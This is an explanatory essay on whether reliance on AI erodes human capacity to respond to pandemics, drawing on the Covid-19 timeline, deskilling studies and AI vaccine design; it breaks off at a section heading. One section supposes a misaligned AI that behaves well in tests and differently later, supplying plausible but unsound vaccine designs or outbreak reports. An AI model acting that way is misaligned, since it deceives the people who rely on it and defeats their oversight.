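# Could people still respond to a pandemic without AI? Dependence on AI and the loss of human capacity

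## What is independent capacity, and why might AI reduce it?

Pandemic response means detecting a new infectious disease early, working out what causes it, and limiting the harm until there is a vaccine or treatment. Governments, hospitals, drug companies and the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, share this work. In recent years they have begun to hand parts of it to artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from data and uses them to make predictions, propose designs or control equipment. They use AI mostly for its speed. The worry is that people who stop doing the work will lose the ability to do it and to tell whether the AI has done it well, and that they will discover this during a pandemic.

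### What people did in 2020

How much capacity people could lose depends on what they could do before they relied on AI. The response to Covid-19 is a good baseline because people ran it with little AI. It also included the stages of any pandemic response, though these overlap in practice.

A pandemic response begins with detection. In its timeline of the pandemic, WHO (2020) records that on 31 December 2019 staff in its China office found a notice about cases of "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The same day, a WHO platform that gathers public reports from around the world picked up a report of the same cluster from ProMED, an alert service run by a society of infectious-disease specialists. This work of collecting and analysing health data to find and follow outbreaks is called surveillance.

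Laboratories then have to identify the pathogen. By 9 January Chinese authorities had established that it was a new coronavirus. On 10 January Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney posted its genetic sequence online as *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (2020), on behalf of a consortium under Yong-Zhen Zhang of Fudan University. Others could then use the sequence to build a test. WHO published the first protocol for one on 13 January and shipped the first kits to its regional offices on 2 February.

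The sequence also let people start on countermeasures (the vaccines, drugs, antibodies and diagnostic tests used against a disease). *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes how scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the company Moderna designed the protein for their vaccine within 24 hours. They based it on the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter human cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and a vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the earlier shape. The team therefore altered two of the spike's building blocks, at positions 986 and 987, to hold it in that shape. They did this on a computer without running a new experiment first, because they had already worked out the same change for MERS, a related coronavirus, during years of earlier research.

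Production of a first batch for human trials began within five days of the sequence's release, but testing took much longer. The first volunteer received a dose in Seattle on 16 March, 66 days after the release (NIH, 2020). That phase 1 trial, which looked mainly at safety, planned for 45 healthy adults in three dose groups. Investigators would review the safety data after four people had received the low dose and four the middle dose, and again before giving anyone the highest dose. The phase 3 trial, which tested whether the vaccine prevents disease, began on 27 July (NIH, *Phase 3 clinical trial of investigational vaccine for COVID-19 begins*, 2020). It was to involve around 30,000 volunteers at 89 US sites (Healio, *NIH announces start of phase 3 trial for COVID-19 vaccine*, 2020).

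Factories must then make the product in quantity, regulators must authorise it, and health services must distribute it. On 2 December the UK authorised a different vaccine of the same general type, from Pfizer and BioNTech, becoming the first Western country to clear a Covid-19 vaccine (Paton, 2020, *U.K. approves Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine and will start distributing it next week*). In the meantime people slowed the spread with quarantine, contact tracing, masks and physical distancing, which need no vaccine.

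The British authorisation came 327 days after the sequence was published. Design, the stage where people are most excited about AI, took Moderna about one day. Trials, manufacture and review took up most of the remaining time.

A response with "little AI" could still include automation. WHO's reporting platform is software, and the timeline doesn't show how much machine learning was behind it, so the baseline is rough. All this capacity also didn't stop the pandemic. Corbett and colleagues reported more than 16 million cases in the first seven months. In February 2020, a joint WHO-China mission had warned that much of the world was not ready to do what China had done to contain the virus. The 2020 baseline shows what people managed to do, which was less than the situation required.

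### Capacity to act and capacity to check

Independent capacity is the people, skills, equipment and procedures a society could use to respond to a pandemic without the AI systems it normally uses. It can include computers, sequencing machines and ordinary statistical software. One part is the capacity to act, which means people can do the work themselves when the AI is absent, such as tracing contacts, designing an antibody or running a production line. The other is the capacity to check whether the AI's work is sound.

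A team may be able to test a vaccine that it could not have designed. According to the MHRA's *UK medicines regulator gives approval for first UK COVID-19 vaccine*, the British regulator's scientists and clinicians reviewed the data on the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine from laboratory studies, clinical trials and manufacturing, and a laboratory within the agency independently tested every batch. None of this requires the skill of designing a vaccine. Most of these checks would have worked the same way if an AI system had proposed the molecule, because a trial measures what happens to vaccinated people, whether or not anyone understands how the vaccine was designed.

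A trial, however, finds only the harms that it is large enough and long enough to detect. If 15,000 people receive a vaccine and none suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 5,000, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of people). And much of what AI might do in a pandemic has no equivalent of a trial. If a system filters thousands of hospital reports, the only check on what it leaves out is someone who knows what a worrying report looks like, or a second source of data.

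People can also keep the capacity to act after losing the capacity to check. For example, factory staff might be able to run a production line by hand but unable to tell whether the recipe an AI system gave them is right.

### Three degrees of reliance

Using AI does not in itself reduce independent capacity. In the lightest form of reliance, AI assists an expert, as when a virologist runs a genetic sequence through a program and interprets the result herself. The American Society for Virology's *Artificial Intelligence and Virology* recommends roughly this use of AI, as a tool that augments human expertise, and urges caution about claims that AI can predict outbreaks.

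In a heavier form of dependence, AI does the work and people review it. For example, the program proposes twenty vaccine designs and a team decides which to make and test. Capacity has been lost only in the heaviest form, where people cannot do the work without AI because nobody available still has the skill or the equipment.

People who review an AI system's work can gradually lose the ability to check it, without anyone deciding that they should. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophy paper, describes a specialist who always accepts an AI system's output, merely passes it on, and eventually loses the skill to challenge it. The paper proposes that experts defer only conditionally, staying active enough to notice when the system is working outside its area of competence. That seems right, but it assumes that employers will pay for the time. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*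 (2026) describes a similar loss among operators who become passive supervisors and no longer follow events closely enough to spot a fault or step in. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "enfeeblement" for the same loss across a whole society, as countless small decisions to delegate add up. These accounts describe how the loss could happen but do not measure how often it does.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could bring about catastrophe, gives a useful test for delegating work to AI, which is whether the delegation can be reversed in practice. An organisation may keep the legal right to switch a system off, and physical access to the switch, and still be unable to use either because it has no fallback, meaning a way of working, kept ready, that does not need the AI. A health agency could check its fallback by switching its system off for a week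 and seeing which work stops.

### The argument in five steps

The case for worrying comes down to five numbered premises, the last of which is the conclusion from the other four.

1. Key tasks in pandemic response pass from people to AI.
2. Skills and equipment that nobody uses decay.
3. People cannot restore them within the time a pandemic allows.
4. The AI may be unavailable or untrustworthy when people need it.
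5. So handing over these tasks can leave people defenceless.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical. Each could be tested for a given task in a given country, and the evidence is much better for some premises than for others.

Premise 1 is partly true already and partly a forecast. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), which tracks progress towards having tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of a new threat, lists ways scientists now use AI, including predicting protein shapes, choosing which part of a pathogen a vaccine should show the immune system, designing antibodies, and flagging animal viruses that might jump between species. But the Secretariat describes the most ambitious system in the report, an AI platform from the vaccine funder CEPI, in the future tense, as one that "will integrate" data from across vaccine development.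 It also treats laboratory validation as essential, so for now AI assists scientists or works under review.

Most of the evidence on premise 2 comes from outside pandemic response. Scientific American reports early signs of deskilling in medicine and computer science. Deskilling is the decline of a skill a person once had because a machine now does the work. Equipment and teams can also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI. The Secretariat reports that the United States has closed its NIH centres for discovering antiviral drugs, along with Project NextGen, another countermeasure programme. Anyone who finds that human capacity has shrunk since 2020 will have to separate the effects of AI from those of budget cuts.

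Premise 3 compares the time needed for a fast pandemic response with the time needed to rebuild a lost skill. The first is well known from Covid-19, when it took 66 days to reach a first trial dose and 327 to reach a Western authorisation. The second is far less certain, though the Seattle institute that gave the first dose credited its readiness to experience as an NIH trial centre since 2007. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) offers a mathematical model in which dependence becomes irreversible once AI passes a critical level of capability. In the model, perfectly reliable AI leaves people the most vulnerable in the long run, and the paper recommends "fire drills" to keep human skills in use. It acknowledges that current evidence supports the model's rates of skill decay but not the thresholds it predicts, so the irreversibility that premise 3 depends on remains a hypothesis.

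Premise 4 is a prediction, though its milder forms are easy to believe. Systems go down, suppliers cut off customers, and attackers break in. Pandemics pose a further problem because AI learns from past data, and there is little past data on a new pathogen. The Secretariat warns that models trained on incomplete data can fail against novel threats. How much this matters depends on timing. AI failures and pandemics will seldom coincide if they occur independently, but they are more likely to coincide if one cause can bring about both.

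Premise 5 follows only if the four premises hold for the same tasks. If AI takes over vaccine design while people keep the ability to trace contacts, run trials and fill vials, then losing the AI means a slower vaccine. A great many people could die as a result, but people would be defenceless only if they had lost capacity at several stages at once, or at a stage for which nothing else can compensate.

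### Misaligned AI and biological defence

The most troubling way premise 4 could come true is through misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, possibly while appearing to cooperate. Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting it so that its outputs score better, rather than by writing out its aims, and it can score well for reasons they did not have in mind. It might then behave well in tests and differently later. People disagree about how likely this is on a dangerous scale. Misalignment could be harder to notice than most breakdowns, because the system could go on supplying vaccine designs and outbreak reports that look fine. The ability to act without the AI helps only people who have noticed that they need to, and noticing requires the capacity to check the AI's work.

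Even people who fear misaligned AI have reason to want AI's help in building biological defences. Pathogens also come from nature, laboratory accidents and people who mean harm, and any of these could cause a pandemic at any time. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, observes that public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread, and that AI-enabled monitoring could shorten the delay. A hostile AI system might also use a pathogen against people, and better defences would guard against that. Some defences, such as a tested vaccine in a freezer, would still work if the AI system that helped to make them later turned out to be untrustworthy. Someone who expects AI to become harder to control therefore has a reason to build as many of these defences as possible with today's systems, while people can still supervise those systems.

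A bolder version of this hope is to build an aligned superintelligence quickly, meaning an AI far more capable than people that does what they intend, so that it can develop countermeasures against any plague. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a forum post, argues that the risks would grow before those countermeasures arrived, because AI speeds up all of biology, including the knowledge needed to make worse pathogens, even if every AI system refuses to help attackers. One commenter replies that developers could steer AI towards monitoring and defence instead of only speeding it up or slowing it down. The post also asks how anyone could judge whether an answer from a far smarter AI is correct. People could partly check a vaccine by testing it in animals and then in a few volunteers at a time, as the Seattle investigators did, but this requires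 people and laboratories able to run the tests without the AI's help.

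## Do people lose skills when machines do the work?

Whether anyone could still run such tests without AI depends on premise 2, that unused skills decay. Researchers have studied this for more than forty years in factories, cockpits, offices and hospitals. The people they studied did not design vaccines or track outbreaks, so the evidence applies to pandemic response only by analogy, and some analogies are much closer than others.

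### How a skill fades

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) set out the basic argument that watching an automatic system and taking over if it goes wrong both need skills which people keep only by running the plant themselves. Engineers who were automating industrial plants often thought operators were unreliable and wanted to remove them, but they could not automate everything, so operators were left with these two jobs.

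Taking over from a machine requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings above and below the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine do the work may control the process like a novice. She also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

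Knowledge also fades. People recall what they know more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge writes that operators at manually run plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that.

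People who monitor machines also lose attention. Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An operator who is out of practice and paying little attention will struggle to judge what the machine does. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem, which is that if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good basis for rejecting any particular decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a randomised trial that fits this worry. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% when diagnosing written cases and those without it scored 74%, although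 the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have gained so little because they could not tell when the model was right.

Doctors also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Sánchez reviews smaller studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and one in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works.

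A person who cannot judge the machine's output has little reason to overrule it, so she relies on it more, practises even less and loses more skill. Bainbridge supported several of these steps with earlier experiments, but she did not follow operators over the years to show that the whole cycle occurs.

Deskilling happens to experts who stop practising, though they still have some skill to fall back on. Newcomers may never become good at the work at all, because the machine did the tasks they would have learned from. *Ontological deskilling*, a theoretical paper on medicine, argues that when a machine takes over, both groups lose chances to repeat a task, have their mistakes corrected and consolidate what they have learned.

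### An accounting firm withdraws its software

The whole loop did show up at AccComp, researchers' pseudonym for a Finnish IT company with nearly 1,000 employees that keeps accounts for other firms. Part of its work concerns fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, whose cost a company writes off over several years. Finnish rules let a company write off different amounts in its accounts and in its tax return, but someone has to track the difference, or it builds up into a mismatch that is very hard to trace. AccComp had specialised software that did all of this and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 its managers withdrew the software to have one simpler system, and the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

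*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) is based on 18 interviews with 16 people, including two from the software's supplier. It describes the software as in use for over a decade. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up based on 25 interviews, dates the software's introduction to 2008, which makes the period of use seven years.

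Once the old software was gone, the accountants often did not know how to calculate and report the write-offs, and some did not know which steps the job involved. The software had automatically allocated the yearly differences between the accounts and the tax return, and now nobody did. People noticed the error only months later, when balance sheets no longer matched and the tax agency and clients began asking questions. While the firm was preparing the switch, the accountants had requested features for the new system. This did not help, partly because nobody acted on their requests and partly because they could not ask for functions they did not know the old software had. The people choosing the new package left out the allocation step as a "luxury feature", without knowing what it was.

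The software worked so well that nobody had noticed the loss. It made no visible errors, and queries from the tax office became rare. When one did arrive, the software had usually prepared the answer, which one accountant recalled simply copying into her reply. The accountants rarely opened the function that explained the software's calculations. One used to stop listening during training on new tax rules because the supplier would build the rules into the software anyway.

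Managers had made one employee responsible for keeping the team's knowledge up to date, and that employee left soon after the decision to drop the software. The managers had only encouraged the others to attend outside training and never tested them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues see a second loop at the level of the organisation, in which automation improved the firm's results, the good results made managers complacent, and the managers then did not enforce the training that would have maintained the skill.

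The accountants regained their skills slowly and with a lot of help. They studied the law and the old software's manual. They could still open the software offline to look at old client records, and they worked backwards from its forms to figure out how it had calculated its figures. The firm hired consultants from the supplier to trace the missing amounts. It also ran workshops, made outside courses compulsory and had staff write manuals for their successors. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, skills were clearly improving. One manager was frustrated by the decision but saw some good in staff understanding the work again.

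This is one firm, and the researchers noticed the loss while studying something else, so we can't infer from the case how common such losses are. They relied on people's memories and did not test anyone's skill before or after. In the 2018 study, only three of the people interviewed had used both systems. The software also followed fixed rules that its supplier wrote, whereas modern AI learns from data. This difference may not matter much for the loss of skill, since the accountants would have stopped practising either way, but it could matter a lot for recovery, since the accountants were able to reconstruct the software's reasoning because it followed set rules.

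### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Researchers have measured doctors' performance directly in colonoscopy. A specialist called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, small growths on its lining. One type, the adenoma, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes it. AI systems analyze the same video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

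*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had worked for 27.6 years on average.

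Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the two groups of patients are comparable, some fall is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

That condition is the study's weak point. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and they had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the adenoma detection rate, and more often male, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but anything else that changed at the four centres between autumn and winter could have contributed. In Sánchez's grading of evidence,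 a before-and-after comparison like this one counts as a signal, which suggests a hypothesis but does not establish it.

The fall may also have mattered less for patients than it appears. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, was 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. But doctors find few of these, and the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of almost half.

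A Norwegian trial, which shares one author with the Polish study, found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. None of these changes was statistically significant. Three of the six did worse afterwards than before, and three did better.

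The two studies tested doctors in different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so on days without it they may have been waiting for its box to appear on the screen. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they had AI, which could explain the loss. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. For the experienced ones, the average examination in the last phase came about four months after the average examination with AI, long enough to get back into old habits. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss is real but temporary.

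The studies also counted different things. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, confirmed by a laboratory. The Norwegian trial counted polyps that the doctor estimated to be at least 5 millimetres, whether or not they were adenomas. If doctors who are used to AI mainly overlook the smallest growths, only the Polish measure would show it. That would also fit with the Polish doctors finding as many advanced adenomas as before.

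The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the AI very little. Their detection rate was no higher with it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have disliked it and rarely used it. If these doctors never came to depend on the AI, their performance had no reason to drop when they worked without it again.

The trial found no significant change for experienced doctors, but its results are compatible with a fall in their detection rate from 28.3% to 23.1%, or 5.2 points, and with a rise to 30.6%. This range comes from the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first, which was 0.93 with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Odds are the number of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp divided by the number in which they did not. In the first phase they found one in 304 examinations and did not in 771, so the odds were 0.394. Multiplying by 0.76 gives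 odds of 0.300, which correspond to a detection rate of 23.1% (0.300 divided by 1.300). The odds ratio does not adjust for differences between patients, and the last phase had fewer patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, who tend to have more polyps.

The Norwegian result narrowly excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but a fall of three or four points would fit both studies. A rough comparison of their odds ratios (0.69 in Poland after adjustment, 0.93 in Norway) gives a p-value of about 0.07, so chance alone could plausibly explain the difference.

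Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held up after its introduction. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result reassuring. But doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. On balance, experienced doctors probably do somewhat worse when an AI they are used to is suddenly switched off, but there is no good evidence yet that the loss lasts.

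### People who never learn the skill

The best experiment on failure to learn comes from software engineering. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, randomly assigned 52 engineers to complete programming tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a code library that was new to them. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Engineers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The assistant saved them little time. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

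Shen and Tamkin assigned the engineers at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from who they were. But they tested only one short session, and engineers who keep using a library might catch up. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code, but the engineers chose how to use it, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

The Norwegian trial included seven less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. AI raised their detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5%, and the rate was 36.3% after the researchers removed the AI. Some doctors did far more examinations in this last phase than others, and after the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the result was almost the same as at the start. The average examination in the last phase took place 17 months after the average one in the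 first, and nobody knows how much these doctors would have improved in that time without AI. If they would normally have improved, staying at the same level was a loss. But it may also be normal, because Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees stopped improving after about 300 procedures. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which is too few to show whether the group lost anything.

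Failure to learn can stay hidden for longer than deskilling, because an organisation can look fully capable until its older staff retire. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an opinion paper on AI in medicine, raises the same worry about doctors early in their careers.

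AccComp had both problems. One accountant had forgotten how to handle fixed assets, and another had never done the work before the software arrived. The result for the firm was much the same, but the second accountant had to learn the job from the beginning while clients waited for correct figures.

### Which parts of a skill go first

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and researchers can safely test them in simulators. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding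 what to do next, and recognising instrument failures.

Hand skills decline somewhat without practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach, and those with less recent practice flew it less precisely. They compared existing groups of pilots, so factors besides practice may have contributed. Together, the two studies suggest that pilots who rely on automation lose some manual precision but have more trouble knowing where they are and what is wrong.

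This matches what happened at AccComp, where the accountants could still enter numbers in a spreadsheet but did not know that a particular number had to be there.

### The calculator objection

Most people would struggle to do long division quickly on paper, but this harms hardly anyone because calculators are cheap and reliable. Why should losing the ability to read outbreak reports or design an antibody be different? Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people can safely lose some skills once a machine makes them obsolete, such as handwriting and manual gear-shifting. They add that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time away from learning useful ones.

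Their own case gives the objection some support. While AccComp used the software, its tax reports were better and its accountants had time for other work. The accounting manager said automation was the right choice because profit margins in his business were so thin. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also wondered how much the recovered skills were worth if the profession was going to automate further.

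AI can increase the number of colonoscopy patients in whom a doctor finds adenomas, even if she gets worse at finding them without it, provided it is on often enough. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. As a rough calculation, if a doctor gains 8.1 points when the AI is on and loses 6.0 points when it is off, she will find adenomas in more of her patients overall as long as the AI is on for at least 43% of her examinations (6.0 divided by 14.1). A hospital whose AI works nearly every day would find adenomas in considerably more patients, even if the whole loss measured in Poland is real. This calculation assumes that the doctor gets the average benefit, which the experienced Norwegian doctors did not.

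It also assumes that every day matters equally. This is reasonable for colonoscopy, where a missed adenoma does about as much harm on one day as on another. It is wrong for pandemics, because a surveillance system that works well for ten years and then misses the start of one outbreak may do more harm through that miss than it prevented in all the years before. How people perform on the few days when the tool fails therefore matters most. Bainbridge argued that a reliable tool makes them perform worse on those days, because operators who rarely have to step in get the least practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

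Calculators also have features that much of AI lacks. Arithmetic never changes, so a calculator that was right last year will be right in the next emergency, whereas an AI system that learned from known pathogens may be wrong about a new one. Anyone who doubts a calculator can estimate the answer in their head or use another calculator, and all calculators are very unlikely to fail on the same day. But several health agencies might depend on the same AI system and have nobody left who could estimate the answer without it.

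The objection therefore holds for only some tasks. An AI program that formats laboratory reports is much like a calculator. People can safely forget how to do the formatting themselves, because mistakes are easy to see and other software could take over. The objection is much weaker when a tool is used in new situations, when its mistakes are hard to spot, or when everyone relies on the same tool.

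### From daily work to rare emergencies

Endoscopists examine patients regularly and learn from the laboratory which of the growths they removed were adenomas. Pandemic specialists may face only one major pandemic in a career. They keep their skills up through related routine work, such as tracking seasonal flu or developing vaccines for known diseases, as the designers of the Moderna vaccine did with MERS. If AI takes over this routine work, their successors will get less practice, and a vaccine scientist might face her first pandemic having never designed a vaccine without AI. The loss could then be larger than in the Polish study, whose doctors still worked without AI on many days. It could also be smaller, because people who rarely do a task are often not very good at it to begin with, and AI may give them more time for drills and fieldwork.

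The accounting and aviation evidence suggests that people lose the ability to check more easily than the ability to act, at least when the task is physical. After a year without practice, someone preparing a laboratory sample will probably be slow and a little clumsy, while someone interpreting raw outbreak data may not realise that a report is missing. This is only a reasonable guess, because it extrapolates from 16 pilots and a handful of accountants, and laboratory work also involves plenty of judgement.

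AccComp found out about its errors because its clients and the tax agency complained. When a health agency's AI overlooks a cluster of unusual pneumonia, however, no one complains until the disease has spread and the agency's staff already need the skill they have lost.

Still, the measured losses are moderate. Even if AI caused the whole fall in Poland, doctors working without it found adenomas in about four-fifths as many patients as before. The accountants lost one specialised part of their job and were relearning it within two years. These studies support premise 2 for people who stop practising, and more strongly for people who never practised, but they provide little evidence of how far a skill would decline after decades of reliance.

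If Pedersen and colleagues are right that experienced people regain their skills once they are back at work, the speed of that recovery matters in a pandemic. If a surveillance team had stopped using AI at the first reports on 31 December 2019 and needed four months to regain its judgement, it would have been ready at the end of April 2020, seven weeks after WHO described Covid-19 as a pandemic.

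## What would be lost if AI designed the vaccines and drugs?

If AI had taken over vaccine design and then became unavailable, designers would also need to regain their old skills quickly. How much skill they had lost would depend on which tasks they had stopped doing. Designing a vaccine takes several skills, and AI has advanced further in some than in others.

### From virus to vaccine candidate

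Designers first choose an antigen, the piece of the pathogen that the vaccine will show the immune system. For Covid-19 this was the spike protein, and for influenza it is usually haemagglutinin, which the virus uses to attach to cells. Because viruses mutate, designers also have to choose a version of the protein. AI tools such as EVEscape, from Harvard Medical School, can help by estimating which mutations would let a virus escape immunity. Gavi's *Forecasting viral mutations* describes a 2023 study that found EVEscape would have predicted the most frequent mutations of the Covid-19 virus had it been available at the start of the pandemic.

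*Algorithm-Optimized H5 Influenza mRNA Vaccine Induces Broad Immune Responses* (2026) describes one way to divide vaccine design between people and software. The researchers downloaded haemagglutinin sequences from H5 bird flu viruses that had infected people, and an algorithm generated three new versions from them. The researchers picked the version closest to a strain from a patient in Jiangsu, China, because it would make their experiments easier to compare. They then used AlphaFold 3, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to check that the new protein would form the same three-part structure as the natural one. If researchers left the choice of data and candidate to AI, they would gradually lose the knowledge of viruses they need to judge which protein is worth targeting.

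Designers then stabilise the antigen so that it keeps the shape the immune system should learn, as the Moderna team did with the spike. *Stabilization of H5 highly pathogenic avian influenza hemagglutinin* (Dosey, Dadonaite and colleagues, 2025) reports that stabilising the antigen also improves the antibody response to H5 vaccines. Designers need to know a protein's structure to stabilise it. The usual way to find the structure is to grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work backwards from the pattern the X-rays make. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, an economics working paper by Hill and Stein (2026), estimates that finding one structure can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more.

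AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without an experiment, and other AI models suggest which of its building blocks to change. People still make the protein and test whether it holds its shape. Designers could lose the ability to understand why a change works, which they also need to spot a bad prediction. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the building blocks AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong place. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a vaccine designer may need the shape it has just before the virus enters a cell.

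The antigen also needs a delivery platform, the technology that gets it into the body. Moderna used mRNA, which instructs a person's own cells to make the protein. Other companies make the protein in a factory and inject it. The *AI projects* of the vaccine funder CEPI (the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations) include matching designs to fast manufacturing platforms. People still have to consider which factories are free and which platforms regulators already know. If they stopped making this choice, they would become less able to recognize designs that look good on a screen but are hard to produce.

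Finally, scientists test candidates in cells and animals and decide which ones to try in people. CEPI funds AI projects to predict side effects and improve trial design, but laboratories still run the experiments and scientists interpret them. Interpreting them takes experience, because a candidate that works well in animals can disappoint in people. For example, researchers at Cambridge used AI to design an antigen against all coronaviruses. Andrew Pollard of the Oxford Vaccine Group, who was not involved, found the evidence from animals compelling. But in the first trial, in 39 people, the vaccine had only a "modest" effect on the immune system, according to MyJoyOnline's *'World-first' vaccine designed by artificial intelligence* (2026), which carries BBC reporting. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and a study of about 200 people will measure the immune response better. Scientists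 who had only ever read an AI system's summaries of animal results would find it harder to judge which results to believe.

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so drug researchers start by testing many molecules against the protein they want to affect. Hill and Stein looked at proteins whose structures AlphaFold had revealed for the first time and found no increase in such tests over three years. That might suggest AI has changed drug design less than vaccine design, but their data leave out viral proteins and much of drug companies' unpublished work. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) lists proof-of-concept projects for its Therapeutics Development Coalition as a priority for 2026, so joint work on drugs is still at an early stage.

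### What AI has designed so far

In June 2022 the South Korean company SK bioscience received a licence for SKYCovione, a Covid-19 vaccine. CEPI's *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes it as the first computationally designed medical product approved anywhere and, "put simply", the first authorised vaccine developed using AI. The Cambridge researchers say their antigen is the first designed entirely by AI to be given to people in a trial. Both claims can be true only if using AI differs from leaving the design to it. This difference matters for independent capacity because engineers who use design software still practise design, which they would not do if they received a finished antigen.

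CEPI has also funded AI-designed antigens against H5N1 bird flu. Vaccine designers usually start with the strain now circulating. In CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design*, Tim Endy, who leads its Disease X programme on unknown pathogens, argues that the current strain will not be the one that causes a pandemic, because the virus would first have to adapt to humans. Scientists therefore used AI models, trained on immunological and structural data, to design proteins that are more stable and include features they expect in future strains.

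CEPI calls the new antigens more effective but gives no trial data, and Endy says only that they could "potentially" protect people very well. A comparison that CEPI (2025) announced with the Serum Institute of India should show whether the AI's changes to the antigen helped. For up to $16.4 million, the Serum Institute will make an ordinary H5 antigen and an AI-optimised one from Houston Methodist Research Institute, using the same production method for both. No results appear to be public yet.

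Endy also reports that designers needed three months to stabilise an antigen for Lassa virus, but only three weeks for Junín, a virus from the same family. CEPI now has designs for 15 viruses in that family and expects to be able to design an antigen for a new member in days or hours. He credits the knowledge the team had built up about the family, so AI alone does not explain the gain in speed. The quick design of the Moderna vaccine likewise relied on earlier work on MERS. If people keep that kind of knowledge, losing the AI might slow them down much less than CEPI's comparisons of months with days suggest.

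### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

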